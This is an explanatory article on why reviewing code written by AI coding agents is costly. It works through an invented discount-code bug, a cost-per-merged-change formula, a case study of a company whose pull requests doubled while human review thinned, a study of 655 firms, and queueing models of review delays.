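# Why reviewing agent-written code is expensive: review time, missing tests and what cannot be checked before release

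## How an agent's code change is checked, and what the checks cost

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and submits a change with little step-by-step direction from a person. Software teams usually run automatic tests on the change, and a colleague may read it, before they release it to users, often to a few of them first. Companies designed this process for code written by people, at the pace people write it.

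Agents have sped up writing code far more than releasing it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, cited in Bhati's *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They estimated that autonomous agents raised the number of commits (saved sets of edits) by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. Bhati, who compiles existing data and adds none, attributes the gap to review, testing and release work that did not speed up. That is plausible, though an agent that saves its work more often makes more commits without producing more software.

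### One change, from request to release

In an invented example, a product manager at an online shop asks an agent to let customers enter discount codes at checkout, with each code working until the end of its last day. The agent finds the checkout files, adds a function that compares the current date with the code's expiry date, and writes two tests. It runs the tests and fixes a misspelt name that the first run exposed. Then it opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the codebase, submitted for checking before anyone merges it into the main version.

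During this first stage, the agent can catch errors that show up when the code runs, such as a crash or a failed test. The shop pays for the machine the agent works on and for tokens, the fragments of text that model providers bill by. It also pays for work that isn't kept. Bhati cites SWE-chat, a Stanford dataset of 6,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into users' commits.

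The new function has a flaw. The shop's servers use UTC, but its customers live in California, so a code that is valid through 30 June stops working for them at 5 p.m. that day.

Opening the pull request starts continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of every proposed change. A server builds the shop's software with the new function and runs the test suite, a set of programs that run the codebase on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. If the agent had broken the postage calculation, a postage test would probably fail within minutes. According to *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018), the checks before a commit at Google include style rules and the test suites related to the change, and a developer must explicitly override a failure to proceed. Whoever runs the project pays for the machine time and for the people who maintain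 the tests.

The agent's two tests use a code that expired last week, which the shop must refuse, and a code that expires next week, which it must accept. Both tests pass. Together they run every line of the new function, so its test coverage, the share of its code that the tests run, is 100%. Neither test uses a code on the evening of its last day. A third test, set at 6 p.m. on 30 June in California, would run no additional lines but would expose the flaw, provided its writer knew that the code should still work then.

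That knowledge is the test oracle, meaning whatever determines whether a program's output on a given input is correct. For the two existing tests, the oracle is a pair of expected answers that the agent wrote from its own reading of the request. If the agent took "day" to mean a day in universal time, it would put the wrong expected answer in the third test, and the test would pass. People write flawed tests too, but when one author writes both the code and the expected answers, a single misreading can affect both.

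Some requirements have no test. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted defects in 25 pull requests to open-source projects and asked agents to review each change against the project's conventions and repair what was wrong. Some defects were visible in the code itself, such as a renamed function whose callers still used the old name. Working alone, the agents repaired those in 14 or 15 of 15 runs, depending on the model. Other defects broke an architectural or process rule, such as the rule that a new command must come with its own test, and the agents repaired those in only 5 to 19 of 45 runs. An agent can hardly enforce a rule that isn't written down where it looks. A checker sold by Wynter's company did much better in the same experiment, but that comparison calls for some caution because of the company's commercial interest and because the agents could not compile code or run tests.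 The difference between the two kinds of defect depends less on the product.

The next step is code review, which means reading a proposed change to decide whether to merge it, send it back or reject it. A colleague opens the pull request and sees the old and new lines side by side, with the test results. She may remember something that no test in the suite covers, such as that the shop's emails promise "until midnight", that another team already has a function for expiry dates, or that the company dropped the whole idea last week. The review takes up her working hours, and the change has to wait in her queue. A human doesn't always review the change, though. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares agent-written and human-written pull requests within the same repositories. Of the agent-written ones with any review on record, 57.63% had reviews from AI systems only, although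 a maintainer can read a change without leaving a record.

Suppose she misses the flaw and merges the change. The shop uses a staged rollout, releasing the change to a small share of users first and widening it if measurements stay normal. Error counts and page speeds do stay normal, because the servers do not record a refused discount code as an error. On the evening of 30 June a few customers write in to complain. A staged rollout can reveal failures that need real users, real data or real load to appear, but only if somebody measures the right thing or complains. Here the failure affects the first users and takes up the time of the support staff and the engineer who has to find the cause. The team then merges a revert, a change that undoes an earlier merged change, and the old checkout is back within the hour. The revert does not recover the lost sales, and it would not have restored customer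 records if the faulty change had deleted them.

### Cost per merged change

A short formula adds up these bills:

cost per merged change = (g + r)/a + mL

Here g is the cost of generating and machine-checking one submission, r is the cost of reviewing it, and a is the share of submissions the team merges. The chance that a merged change has a defect everyone missed is m, and L is the loss such a defect causes. The formula divides by a because rejected work also costs money. If a team merges half of what it receives, it pays on average for two submissions and two reviews per merged change.

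With the invented values g = $20, r = $50, a = 0.5, m = 1% and L = $5,000, the first term is ($20 + $50)/0.5 = $140 and the second is 1% × $5,000 = $50, for a total of $190. The table changes one value at a time.

| Change to the invented numbers | Cost per merged change |
|---|---|
| None | $190 |
| Generation and machine checking become free (g = 0) | $150 |
| Review takes half the time (r = $25) | $140 |
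| The team merges more of what it receives (a = 0.7) | $150 |
| Twice as many defects slip through (m = 2%) | $240 |
| Each missed defect costs ten times as much (L = $50,000) | $640 |

Free generation saves $40. If the free generator also doubles the rate of missed defects, the shop is $10 worse off than before.

Measured prices suggest that $20 is, if anything, too high for g. Wynter's agents, working alone, cost between $0.06 and $0.91 per change at November 2026 list prices, excluding testing. *ACEM* (El-Ramly, 2026), a proposed cost model for agent-written software, cites Anthropic's figure of about $13 per developer per active day for typical use of Claude Code. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real programming tasks. Two runs at the same task could differ up to thirtyfold in tokens, though the most expensive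 run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The models also used more tokens on the tasks that all of them failed than on those that all of them solved, apparently because they could not reliably detect when they were stuck.

A cheaper model can cost more overall once review is included. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes questions about codebases and test writing, Gemini 3 Flash cost about $0.35 per task and passed roughly 15% of the time, while GPT-5.4 cost about $1.90 and passed roughly 40%. Gemini 3 Flash was therefore cheaper per success, at about $2.33 compared with $4.75. But if human review costs $50 per attempt and the share of attempts merged equals the pass rate, each accepted result costs about $336 with Gemini 3 Flash and $130 with GPT-5.4, excluding the cost of any missed defects. A benchmark's pass rate is only a stand-in for a reviewer's decision.

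Whether the shop would save money by dropping review depends on what the reviewer has been rejecting. Without review, r is zero, everything that passes the tests gets merged, a is 1, and the cost per merged change is $20 + mL. That stays below $190 as long as m stays below 3.4%. The reviewer had been rejecting five out of ten submissions. If those five were merely unwanted or clumsy, the shop has been overpaying for review. If one of them contained a $5,000 defect, m rises to about 10.5% and the cost per merged change to $545. A team that does not record why it rejects changes cannot tell which case it is in.

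The variables are therefore not independent, since stricter reading raises r, lowers a and should lower m. L is an average that a few disasters may dominate. The formula also leaves out delay and the cost of running a design under real traffic. Bhati and El-Ramly propose fuller schemes. Bhati lists nine cost terms, including model inference, security scanning and incidents, and proposes a "Verification Tax", the cost of automated tests, review, security analysis and rework divided by the cost of generation. This ratio would be a poor target because it rises whenever generation gets cheaper, even if nobody spends more time on checking, and Bhati warns against minimising it. El-Ramly adds up model use, human oversight and infrastructure, with correction factors for retries and for the growing text an agent has to reread, but leaves the constants blank until project data are available.

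### What human review cost before agents

Formal review dates from 1976, when Michael Fagan described code inspections at IBM, in which a group went through code line by line in planned meetings. Most companies later moved to a lighter process, in which one or two colleagues read a change on screen when they have time. Researchers have measured how many hours this takes, and the figures vary with the method.

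Open-source developers surveyed by Bosu and Carver in 2013 reported spending an average of 6.4 hours a week on code review, or 16% of a 40-hour week. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) repeats that figure, and *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015), by the Microsoft engineers Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, rounds it to six hours. Sadowski and colleagues had better evidence, the logs of Google's review tool. They counted the time between a reviewer's successive actions on a change, ended a session after ten minutes of inactivity, and found a mean of 3.2 hours a week (8% of a 40-hour week) and a median of 2.6. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), which argues that agents should replace human reviewers, credits the same Google study with a figure of 10 to 15% of working hours, well above what the study measured.

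Other estimates are both higher and lower. *Learning to Boost the Efficiency of Modern Code Review* (2021) gives 5.2 to 10 hours a week for three projects at a German firm, based partly on how long tasks stayed in the review stage, which may include waiting. The 100 people surveyed for *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) reported a median of about three hours a week, and 47% expected to spend more in five years' time. Ten developers interviewed for *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) averaged four hours. Most developers seem to spend between a twelfth and a sixth of their working week on review.

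In the Google logs, the median reviewer handled four changes a week in those 2.6 hours, or about 39 minutes each. The median change touched 24 lines, which gives a reading speed of roughly 37 changed lines an hour. The 39 minutes are the more useful number, because dividing medians by one another is crude and a reviewer reads far more than the changed lines. At a hypothetical wage of $75 an hour, they cost about $49, close to the $50 used for r above. This excludes the author's time, for which Bhati cites a Google figure of about 60 minutes of active work between sending a change for review and submitting it. If an employee has to do that work for an agent's pull request, r rises to $125 and the cost per merged change to $340.

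*Effective Technical Reviews* (2024) recommends that review meetings last about an hour, and at most two hours, because attention fades, so longer sessions are not an easy solution. This recommendation is a practitioner's rule rather than a measurement.

### What reviewers found

The best-known study of what code review yields is *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013). Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 developers and testers at Microsoft review code, sorted 570 review comments by content, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Among the programmers, 44% said finding defects was their top reason for reviewing. But only 14% of the comments were about defects, and most of those were about small logic errors, such as a wrong condition; six were about a high-level design problem. Another 29% were about improving code that already worked, such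 as making it more readable or removing unused lines.

Two years later, in a two-page summary of a talk, Czerwonka and colleagues reported similar results from Microsoft, where about 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect and at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain. At Google, Sadowski and colleagues asked 44 engineers about the review of one recent change, and two said the comments had revealed a bug. All 44 still agreed that code review there was valuable. One of Google's first employees told the researchers that its main purpose had been to make developers write code that others could understand.

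The share of review comments that concern defects is not the share of defects that review finds, as the Entropic Thoughts post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* points out. If a change contains one defect and the reviewer leaves seven comments, one of which catches it, only 14% of the comments concern defects, but the reviewer has found every defect. A low share of defect comments therefore doesn't support the conclusion in the title of the Microsoft talk, that review is poor at catching defects. Estimating m requires counting the defects that got past review, which none of these three studies did.

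Catching a bug in two of 44 changes isn't necessarily a bad return. At that rate, about 4.5%, a $50 review pays for itself if the average bug it catches would have cost more than $1,100. Review can therefore be worthwhile even if it rarely catches a bug, depending on L. But the sample is tiny, and later tests might have caught the same bugs for less.

### Why the reviewer has to reconstruct the intent

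Bacchelli and Bird attributed the shortage of deep findings to how hard it is to understand a change. The reviewers they interviewed named this as their main difficulty, and one tester said that "understanding the code takes most of the reviewing time". In the survey, programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding. Comments on naming and layout require much less, which may be why they are so common.

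Reviewing code is inherently difficult because code records what a program does but leaves out most of why. In the discount example, the line that compares two dates is right if the shop's day ends at midnight universal time and wrong if it ends at midnight in California, and the line doesn't show which is true. To judge it, a reviewer has to work out what the requester wanted, how the author interpreted the request, and what the surrounding code assumes about time. The author worked this out while writing the code, and the reviewer has to reconstruct it from the result.

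How long that takes depends on what she already knows. Of the 873 programmers, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mostly deeper. Czerwonka and colleagues found that programmers judged 33% of the comments on their code useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about 67% by the reviewer's third time there. An hour of review is therefore more useful from someone who knows the checkout code, and a sudden increase in pull requests may well send more of them to reviewers who don't.

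AI agents also use more tokens when they review code that is harder to maintain. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, ran the same set of AI review and repair agents over 465 agent-written pull requests and scored the changed files from 1 to 10 for ease of maintenance. Each additional point was associated with 3.5 to 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the model. On lower-scoring files, the reviewing agents took more turns but didn't write more comments. File size accounted for the link, because the agents used the extra tokens to read the code around the change.

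Microsoft's reviewers reported that when the text of a change left its purpose unclear, they went and talked to the author in 20 to 40% of cases. With an agent's pull request, it is less clear whom to ask. The product manager knows what she asked for but may never have opened the function. The agent can explain the code on demand, but its explanation may rest on the same misreading of "day" as the code, so the reviewer has to check it against what the shop actually promised its customers.

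## A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers by email to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer per month within twelve months. The company paid for their AI coding tools and did not cap tokens. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traces what followed, using company records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The anonymous company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

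The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month from January to April 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Merged pull requests per engineer, the company's own metric, rose by a factor of 2.31 when idle months are included.

Pull requests got bigger, even though a target like this tempts people to split their work into smaller ones. The median grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Longer working time explains little of the rise in the number of pull requests. The average developer went from 14 to 15 active days a month and from 1.4 to 2.5 pull requests per active day, although activity outside usual hours did rise from 7% to 11% of the total. The number of files per pull request did not grow, which may mean that AI tools write wordier code and that the extra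 lines contain less work than they seem to.

### How much of the increase came from AI

Comparing 21.2 with 44.3 doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because the difference also includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company in a year, such as new projects and pressure from the order itself. Comparing AI users with non-users wouldn't isolate it either, because the early adopters were far more productive than their colleagues before they started using the tools.

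He and his colleagues therefore used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares each developer with her own past and then removes the change seen among her colleagues. Suppose a developer opens 20 pull requests a month before she starts using Claude Code and 30 afterwards, 1.5 times as many. Over the same months, colleagues whose use of AI did not change go from 20 to 24, or 1.2 times as many. She would presumably have risen by 1.2 times anyway, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.5/1.2 = 1.25 times. The design is "staggered" because people started in different months, so each developer's before and after are measured from her own starting month, taken from the tools' usage logs. Of the 564 developers with at least three active months, 451 adopted Claude Code or the AI code editor Cursor, and 113 never did. The adopters' output was flat before they started; the comparison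 would have been misleading if it had already been climbing.

In the version that the researchers prefer, the model has four parts:

log(monthly pull requests) = developer's usual level + month effect + adoption jump + b × log(1 + AI-written lines so far)

The first part accounts for lasting differences between developers, and the month effect accounts for whatever raised or lowered everyone's output in a given month. The adoption jump is 0.11 on the log scale, or about 12% more pull requests. The value of b is 0.025, so each doubling of a developer's accumulated AI-written lines is associated with about 1.7% more pull requests. At the level of use developers had reached by April 2026, the adoption jump and the accumulated-use term add up to 0.38, or 1.46 times as many pull requests.

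The raw figure of 2.09 is higher mainly because it includes growth that the month effects remove. Output rose across the company in early 2026, including among people who had not adopted the tools. The same model gives 1.72 if a single before-and-after term for the June order replaces the month effects. Staff turnover does not explain the gap, since the 246 developers who were active throughout increased their output 2.3 times.

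The 1.46 could be too low because 36 of the 113 supposed non-users had opened at least one pull request with the company's "created by AI" label, so the model counts some of AI's contribution as a general trend. It could also be too high, since accumulated use supplies 0.27 of the 0.38, and a developer who ships more code for any reason also accumulates more AI-written lines. He and colleagues therefore call the accumulated-use part an association. The logarithm also makes it hard to separate the effect of starting to use AI from the effect of practice, because the first 1,000 AI-written lines, which a busy developer could pass within weeks, already contribute 0.17.

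The ordinary model also compares later adopters with early adopters whose output is still growing, which distorts its estimate. Two methods that avoid this problem put the average effect of adoption at 18% and 14%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with 22% in the ordinary model with month effects. He et al. argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. AI probably raised output, but the evidence for the 12% jump is stronger than the evidence for the 46% total.

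The researchers could not tell whether better models contributed. When they tested a made-up model release in August 2025, a month with no real one, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases.

### Where the reviews went

Reviewers had to handle the whole increase in pull requests, whether it came from new developers or more productive ones. The company's total grew by a factor of 3.1, and the share carrying the AI label rose from almost none to about 90%. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The pull requests were also longer than before.

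The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, and the share that a person approved without writing anything stayed at around half.

People reviewed more changes than before, which these percentages don't show. The table starts from 100 pull requests in early 2025 and applies the reported shares to the growth in volume, assuming both refer to the same months.

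| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes as before. Reviews with written comments grew by about two thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers, and almost all the other added reviews were approvals without comments. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The number of changes with no human review rose ninefold. Because the company deploys automatically, a customer may be the first person other than the author to notice a fault in some of these changes.

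A reviewer may approve a change without comment after reading it carefully and finding no problems, and half of all changes were already approved without comment before the increase. But written comments did not increase as much as the number of changes. Reviewers may have run out of time, or the AI reviewer may have raised the obvious problems first, so that authors had fixed them before a colleague looked. That would be good news if automated review catches what a colleague would have caught, but these records cannot show whether it does.

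The waiting times suggest that a shortage of reviewers' time was at least part of the reason. At the 2025 peak, the slowest tenth of pull requests took about 66 hours or more from first commit to merge or closure. This figure fell in early 2026 because the company sent a smaller share of its changes through review with written human comments. For changes that did receive such comments, the figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase.

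Changes with the AI label took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than unlabelled changes by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. But that time includes hours when nobody is working on the change, and authors may take longer to answer questions about code they did not write. Labelled changes also drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision, which He and colleagues interpret as reviewers engaging more with the code. Fiona Chen and James Stratton also found slower reviews with more comments in a study across firms, described in TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*.

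Labelled changes were about as likely to receive a human review as comparable unlabelled ones. The company seems to have reduced human review in general, including for code written by people.

### Tool spending against reviewer time

Average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Dividing $856 by the study's 44.3 pull requests gives about $19 in tokens for each. This is close to the invented $20 for generation in the cost formula and far above the $0.91 or less per change in Wynter's experiment. The $19 includes spending on sessions that never led to a pull request and excludes spending on other tools.

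At the hypothetical wage of $75 an hour, the $19 spent on tokens would pay for about 15 minutes of a reviewer's time. If every change got the 39 minutes derived from Google's logs, review would cost $49 per change, still about two and a half times as much as the tokens.

The $19 is an average over all pull requests, including those developers would have opened without AI. If AI multiplied output by 1.46, about 14 of the 44 monthly pull requests exist because of it, and the tokens cost about $61 per additional pull request. A full review at $49 would bring that to about $110, excluding the author's time, the test machines and any missed defects.

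If developers shared the work equally and spent 39 minutes reviewing each change, each developer would have spent about 3.2 hours a week on review in early 2025 and about 6.6 hours by April 2026. Few developers spend that long on review. In the survey for *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), 84% of research software developers said they spent up to five hours a week on it.

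The company avoided most of that cost. The share of pull requests with a commented human review fell by 18 percentage points, which at $49 per review saves about $9 per pull request. But if a missed defect costs $5,000, as in the earlier example, one additional missed defect per 570 or so pull requests cancels the saving. The company can know whether it came out ahead only if it would have noticed an increase that small.

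### Reverts and follow-up fixes

The company merged about the same share of its pull requests as before, and its revert rate held steady or fell slightly. He et al. treat this only as evidence against an acute collapse in quality. At three times the volume, a steady revert rate still means about three times as many reverts.

The revert rate is also a narrow measure. A team reverts a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. In the discount-code example, the engineer could have corrected the time zone instead, and the fault would not have counted towards the revert rate. Agents make such repairs easier, so a team that uses them may revert less often even if just as many defects get through. An undiscovered security hole does not lead to a revert either. Some apparent reverts also come from redesign or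 other maintenance rather than defects, as *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out.

Revert rates differ widely between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests written by five coding agents and by people in public repositories. Projects reverted 6.1% of the changes by OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% of those by people and 14.5% of those by Cognition's Devin. An overall revert rate for "AI code" therefore depends on which agents wrote the code, and probably also on what people asked them to do.

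At the company, developers' AI-labelled changes were reverted less often than their unlabelled ones. After the June order, the gap was 6.7 percentage points, with author, month and size held constant. Most of that gap probably reflects which changes received the label. Developers chose which tasks to give an agent, and the researchers could not see how the company attached the label. Developers may well have kept the risky or unclear tasks for themselves, especially towards the end, when only about one change in ten was unlabelled. If AI authorship prevented so many reverts, developers' revert rates should have fallen by several percentage points as AI took over most of their changes. The estimated fall after adoption was 0.4 points, barely distinguishable from zero.

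He and colleagues also checked whether the same developer opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days of each merged pull request. The base rate was 45.5%, and it was 5.3 percentage points higher after AI-labelled changes. Developers were also 4.8 points more likely to follow a labelled change with a new feature, which doesn't indicate a defect, so they seem simply to have been busier. The researchers estimated the excess of fixes over features at 0.3 points, well within chance.

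This check is sensible but too coarse to settle the matter. It counts any fix anywhere in the repository, and a developer who opens ten pull requests a week will often open an unrelated fix. It misses fixes made by colleagues or made later, although a second version with a 14-day window gave a similar result. The reported estimate and its p-value of 0.78 imply a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. One additional defect per 570 changes, an increase of 0.18 points, would cancel the $9 saving, and the test could have missed an increase ten times that size. Few follow-up fixes concern a $5,000 defect, but the check cannot distinguish them from the rest.

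The study also found that at April 2026 levels of AI use, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 2.1 times as many new features and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They may have been fixing old bugs that nobody had had time for, or they may have had more new bugs to fix. The company's issue tracker might have shown which, but the researchers did not have access to it. They sorted the pull requests mainly by title and could not classify a third of them. Research on public code gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Rahman and Shihab in which developers modified agent-written code less often than human-written code, but more often to correct it than to adapt it to new needs.

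In Bacchelli and Bird's sample at Microsoft, twice as many review comments were about improving working code as were about defects. If colleagues comment on half the share of changes they used to, the most likely result is code that works now but is harder to understand and change later, which would not show up in reverts or quick fixes. The share of AI-labelled changes rose fastest after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026, so such problems had little time to build up. The study has no direct measure of maintainability or of incidents after release.

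### Old code and other companies

The gain depended heavily on the age of the code. In repositories created since 2022, developers who adopted AI opened 44% more pull requests. In older repositories the estimated increase was 12%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant. The oldest part of the codebase, a core written in Ruby, dates from 2012.

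He and colleagues do not establish why. One possible reason is that old code often contains undocumented assumptions, and an agent has to read more of it before changing anything. That would fit Gullstrand Heander and colleagues' finding that reviewing agents use more tokens on files that are harder to maintain. But the company was also starting many new projects, and its number of repositories grew from about 500 to over 1,000 between 2024 and 2026. New projects produce many small, separate tasks, whether people or agents do the work. Under either explanation, a bank or an insurer whose systems are decades old should not plan for a doubling.

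The company was a favourable place to try this in other ways too. It sells AI features, encourages its developers to experiment and pays for as many tokens as they want. The researchers consider its gain in output closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. The effect on review is harder to generalise to other companies. A firm with a smaller increase in pull requests would put less strain on its reviewers, but one with weaker tests or monitoring would take a greater risk by letting a third of its changes through without human review.

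Human review has not declined everywhere that developers use agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public repositories of AI developers and of larger organisations with AI projects. About 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use in these repositories received a human review, roughly the same share as before agents came into use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for it.

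Unlike the company, a broader sample of open-source projects moved toward more review. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 34% of the repositories with agent-written pull requests merged all of them without review in May 2025, but only 13% did by February 2026. Over roughly the same period, the median time to merge an agent-written pull request rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours. These projects started with much less review than the company did, and no executive had asked them to merge twice as much. For companies that set such a target, He and colleagues recommend tracking review waiting times, queue length and the rate of reverts or incidents alongside the number of merged pull requests.

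## Review queues at 655 software firms

One company's records are not enough to tell whether AI usually leads to less human review, especially when an executive there had ordered staff to merge twice as many changes. Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard, studied hundreds of firms for their working paper *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, which has not yet been peer-reviewed. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software that engineering departments use to monitor their own work. The revision of 14 November 2026, as summarised by Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, covers 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026.

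The events include pull requests, calendar entries and tickets in Jira, a program teams use to track features and bugs. Chen and Stratton used differences in when firms adopted AI tools to compare firms before and after adoption. A study by He and colleagues made a similar comparison among the developers of a single company. Comparing whole firms works better for studying review, because an engineer who starts using an agent makes more work for colleagues who don't use one. Comparing her with those colleagues would miss that effect.

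In an earlier post on the project, *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton dated a firm's adoption from when it started using a business licence for an AI tool. If they dated the adoption of agents the same way, engineers already using agents on private accounts would make the estimates too low.

The table gives their estimates for the adoption of coding agents, as Woodruff reports them.

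| Measure | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer to start | +59.9% |
| Time from the start of review to approval | +58.5% |
| Comments per pull request | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Resolved Jira issues | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
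| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Two days before publishing this summary, Woodruff wrote that most teams rubber-stamp the extra code. Woodruff withdrew that claim after reading the paper and now describes review at these firms as slower and more rigorous. The evidence that review is slower is good, but the evidence that it is more rigorous is weaker, because reviewers seem to have spent about as much time per line as before. Dividing one estimate by another is rough, but pull requests seem to have grown about 6% longer, and the labour spent reviewing each one also rose by about 6%.

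The increase in comments may not come from people either. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) describes an earlier version of the paper, with data up to March 2026. In that version, comments per pull request rose by 35%, and AI systems wrote 23% of all review comments. If the 35% includes AI comments, and AI wrote almost none before, people were writing only about 4% more comments per pull request. In the same version, though, the share of pull requests that human reviewers sent back for correction almost doubled, so either reviewers had become stricter or the code had become worse.

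The number of bug reports held steady as firms merged more changes, so the chance that a merged change contains a missed defect (m in the cost formula) may have fallen. But engineers with an agent may fix bugs without opening tickets. Jellyfish, writing about a preliminary version of the study, also suggested that many companies were giving AI their lower-risk work. As Woodruff points out, bug reports don't measure outages, on which the paper has no data.

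### Why waiting grows faster than work

Suppose a team can review 10 changes a day and receives 7. The simplest standard model of a queue assumes that changes arrive at random, that review times vary at random around an average, and that the team reviews one change at a time. The average time from submission to approval, in days, is then

time in system = 1/(capacity − arrivals)

At 7 arrivals a day, this is 1/(10 − 7), or a third of a day. At 9.5 arrivals a day, it is 1/(10 − 9.5), or two days, so a 36% increase in arrivals makes the time six times as long.

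To derive the formula, suppose a new change arrives with N changes ahead of it. It waits for their reviews and then its own, and each review takes a tenth of a day on average, so it spends (N + 1)/10 days in the system. If 7 changes arrive each day and each stays T days, there are 7T in the system on average. So T = (7T + 1)/10, which gives T = 1/3 of a day. With 9.5 arrivals a day, the same equation gives T = 2 days, because longer stays lengthen the queue, which lengthens stays further.

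A team needs slack because changes arrive in clumps, and reviewers who have nothing to do on Monday can't save those hours for a rush on Thursday. The increase from 7 to 9.5 arrivals a day cuts the team's slack from 3 reviews a day to half a review. At 9.9 arrivals a change takes ten days on average, and at 10 or more the queue keeps growing.

Pull requests at the firms in the study rose by almost exactly as much as in this example, but the time to approval rose by 56% instead of 500%. Their reviewers may have had more slack to begin with. If a team can review 10 pull requests a day, a rise from 5 arrivals a day to 6.8 lengthens the time to approval by 56%. Teams also add capacity when work piles up. If the team in the example had raised its capacity from 10 reviews a day to about 11.4, the rise to 9.5 arrivals would have lengthened the time by only a little over half. Added capacity probably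 explains much of the difference, since labour spent on review rose by 43.4%.

The formula also treats a team as one reviewer with one queue. Suppose ten reviewers, each able to review one change a day, share a queue. By the standard formula for several reviewers, a change takes about 1.1 days when 7 changes arrive a day and 2.7 days when 9.5 arrive, an increase by a factor of 2.5. Reviews are also delayed by things that have little to do with the queue. TechRadar reported that, in the earlier version of the paper, the average review process went from 7.03 days to 10.48. Reading a change takes well under a day, so most of that time must have gone on nights, weekends, other work and waiting for the author to reply.

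### A delay is not a loss of output

Chen and Stratton conclude that code review becomes the bottleneck. The waiting times alone don't establish this, because a queue can delay work without reducing output. In the example with 9.5 arrivals a day and a two-day stay, 19 changes are in the system, compared with about 2 before. The 17 additional changes are less than two days' work, and once the queue has settled, the team approves 9.5 changes a day, as many as it receives. Review limits output directly only if the queue keeps growing or people abandon changes while they wait.

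Something else must therefore help to explain why pull requests rose by 35.7% while the number of resolved issues rose by only 13.7%. Teams may abandon more of what agents write. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports usage data that LinearB, which sells tools for managing software development, collected from its customers. The data cover 2.7 million pull requests at 253 organisations. The best-performing organisations merged 79% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's. The weaker ones merged only 37% of agents' pull requests. LinearB sells a product meant to solve this problem, and the comparison doesn't adjust for what the agents were working on.

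Finishing an issue may also take more pull requests now, because the first attempt needs a repair or because an agent splits the work differently. Some of the additional code may never have had a ticket. Woodruff attributes the gap to reviewers catching bad code and sending it back. That fits the earlier version, in which requests for correction nearly doubled, but sending a change back should mostly delay it, unless the author gives up or the corrections take time away from the next feature.

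### Who knows the code

People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. To judge how high that is, we would need to know how often a randomly chosen colleague would also have known the code. Woodruff puts this at 17.2%, but that is exactly 100% minus 82.8%, so it may be a misreading.

If reviewers have to know the code, a firm can't treat them as one shared pool. Suppose each of the ten reviewers in the earlier example knows a different part of the codebase and reviews only changes to that part. Each reviewer then has a separate queue, with 0.95 changes arriving a day and capacity to review one. The total work and capacity are unchanged, but a change now takes an average of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 days to get through review, compared with 2.7 days with the shared queue. Real teams are somewhere in between, since most code has more than one person who knows it. A firm's total review hours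 are therefore a poor guide to how long a change will wait.

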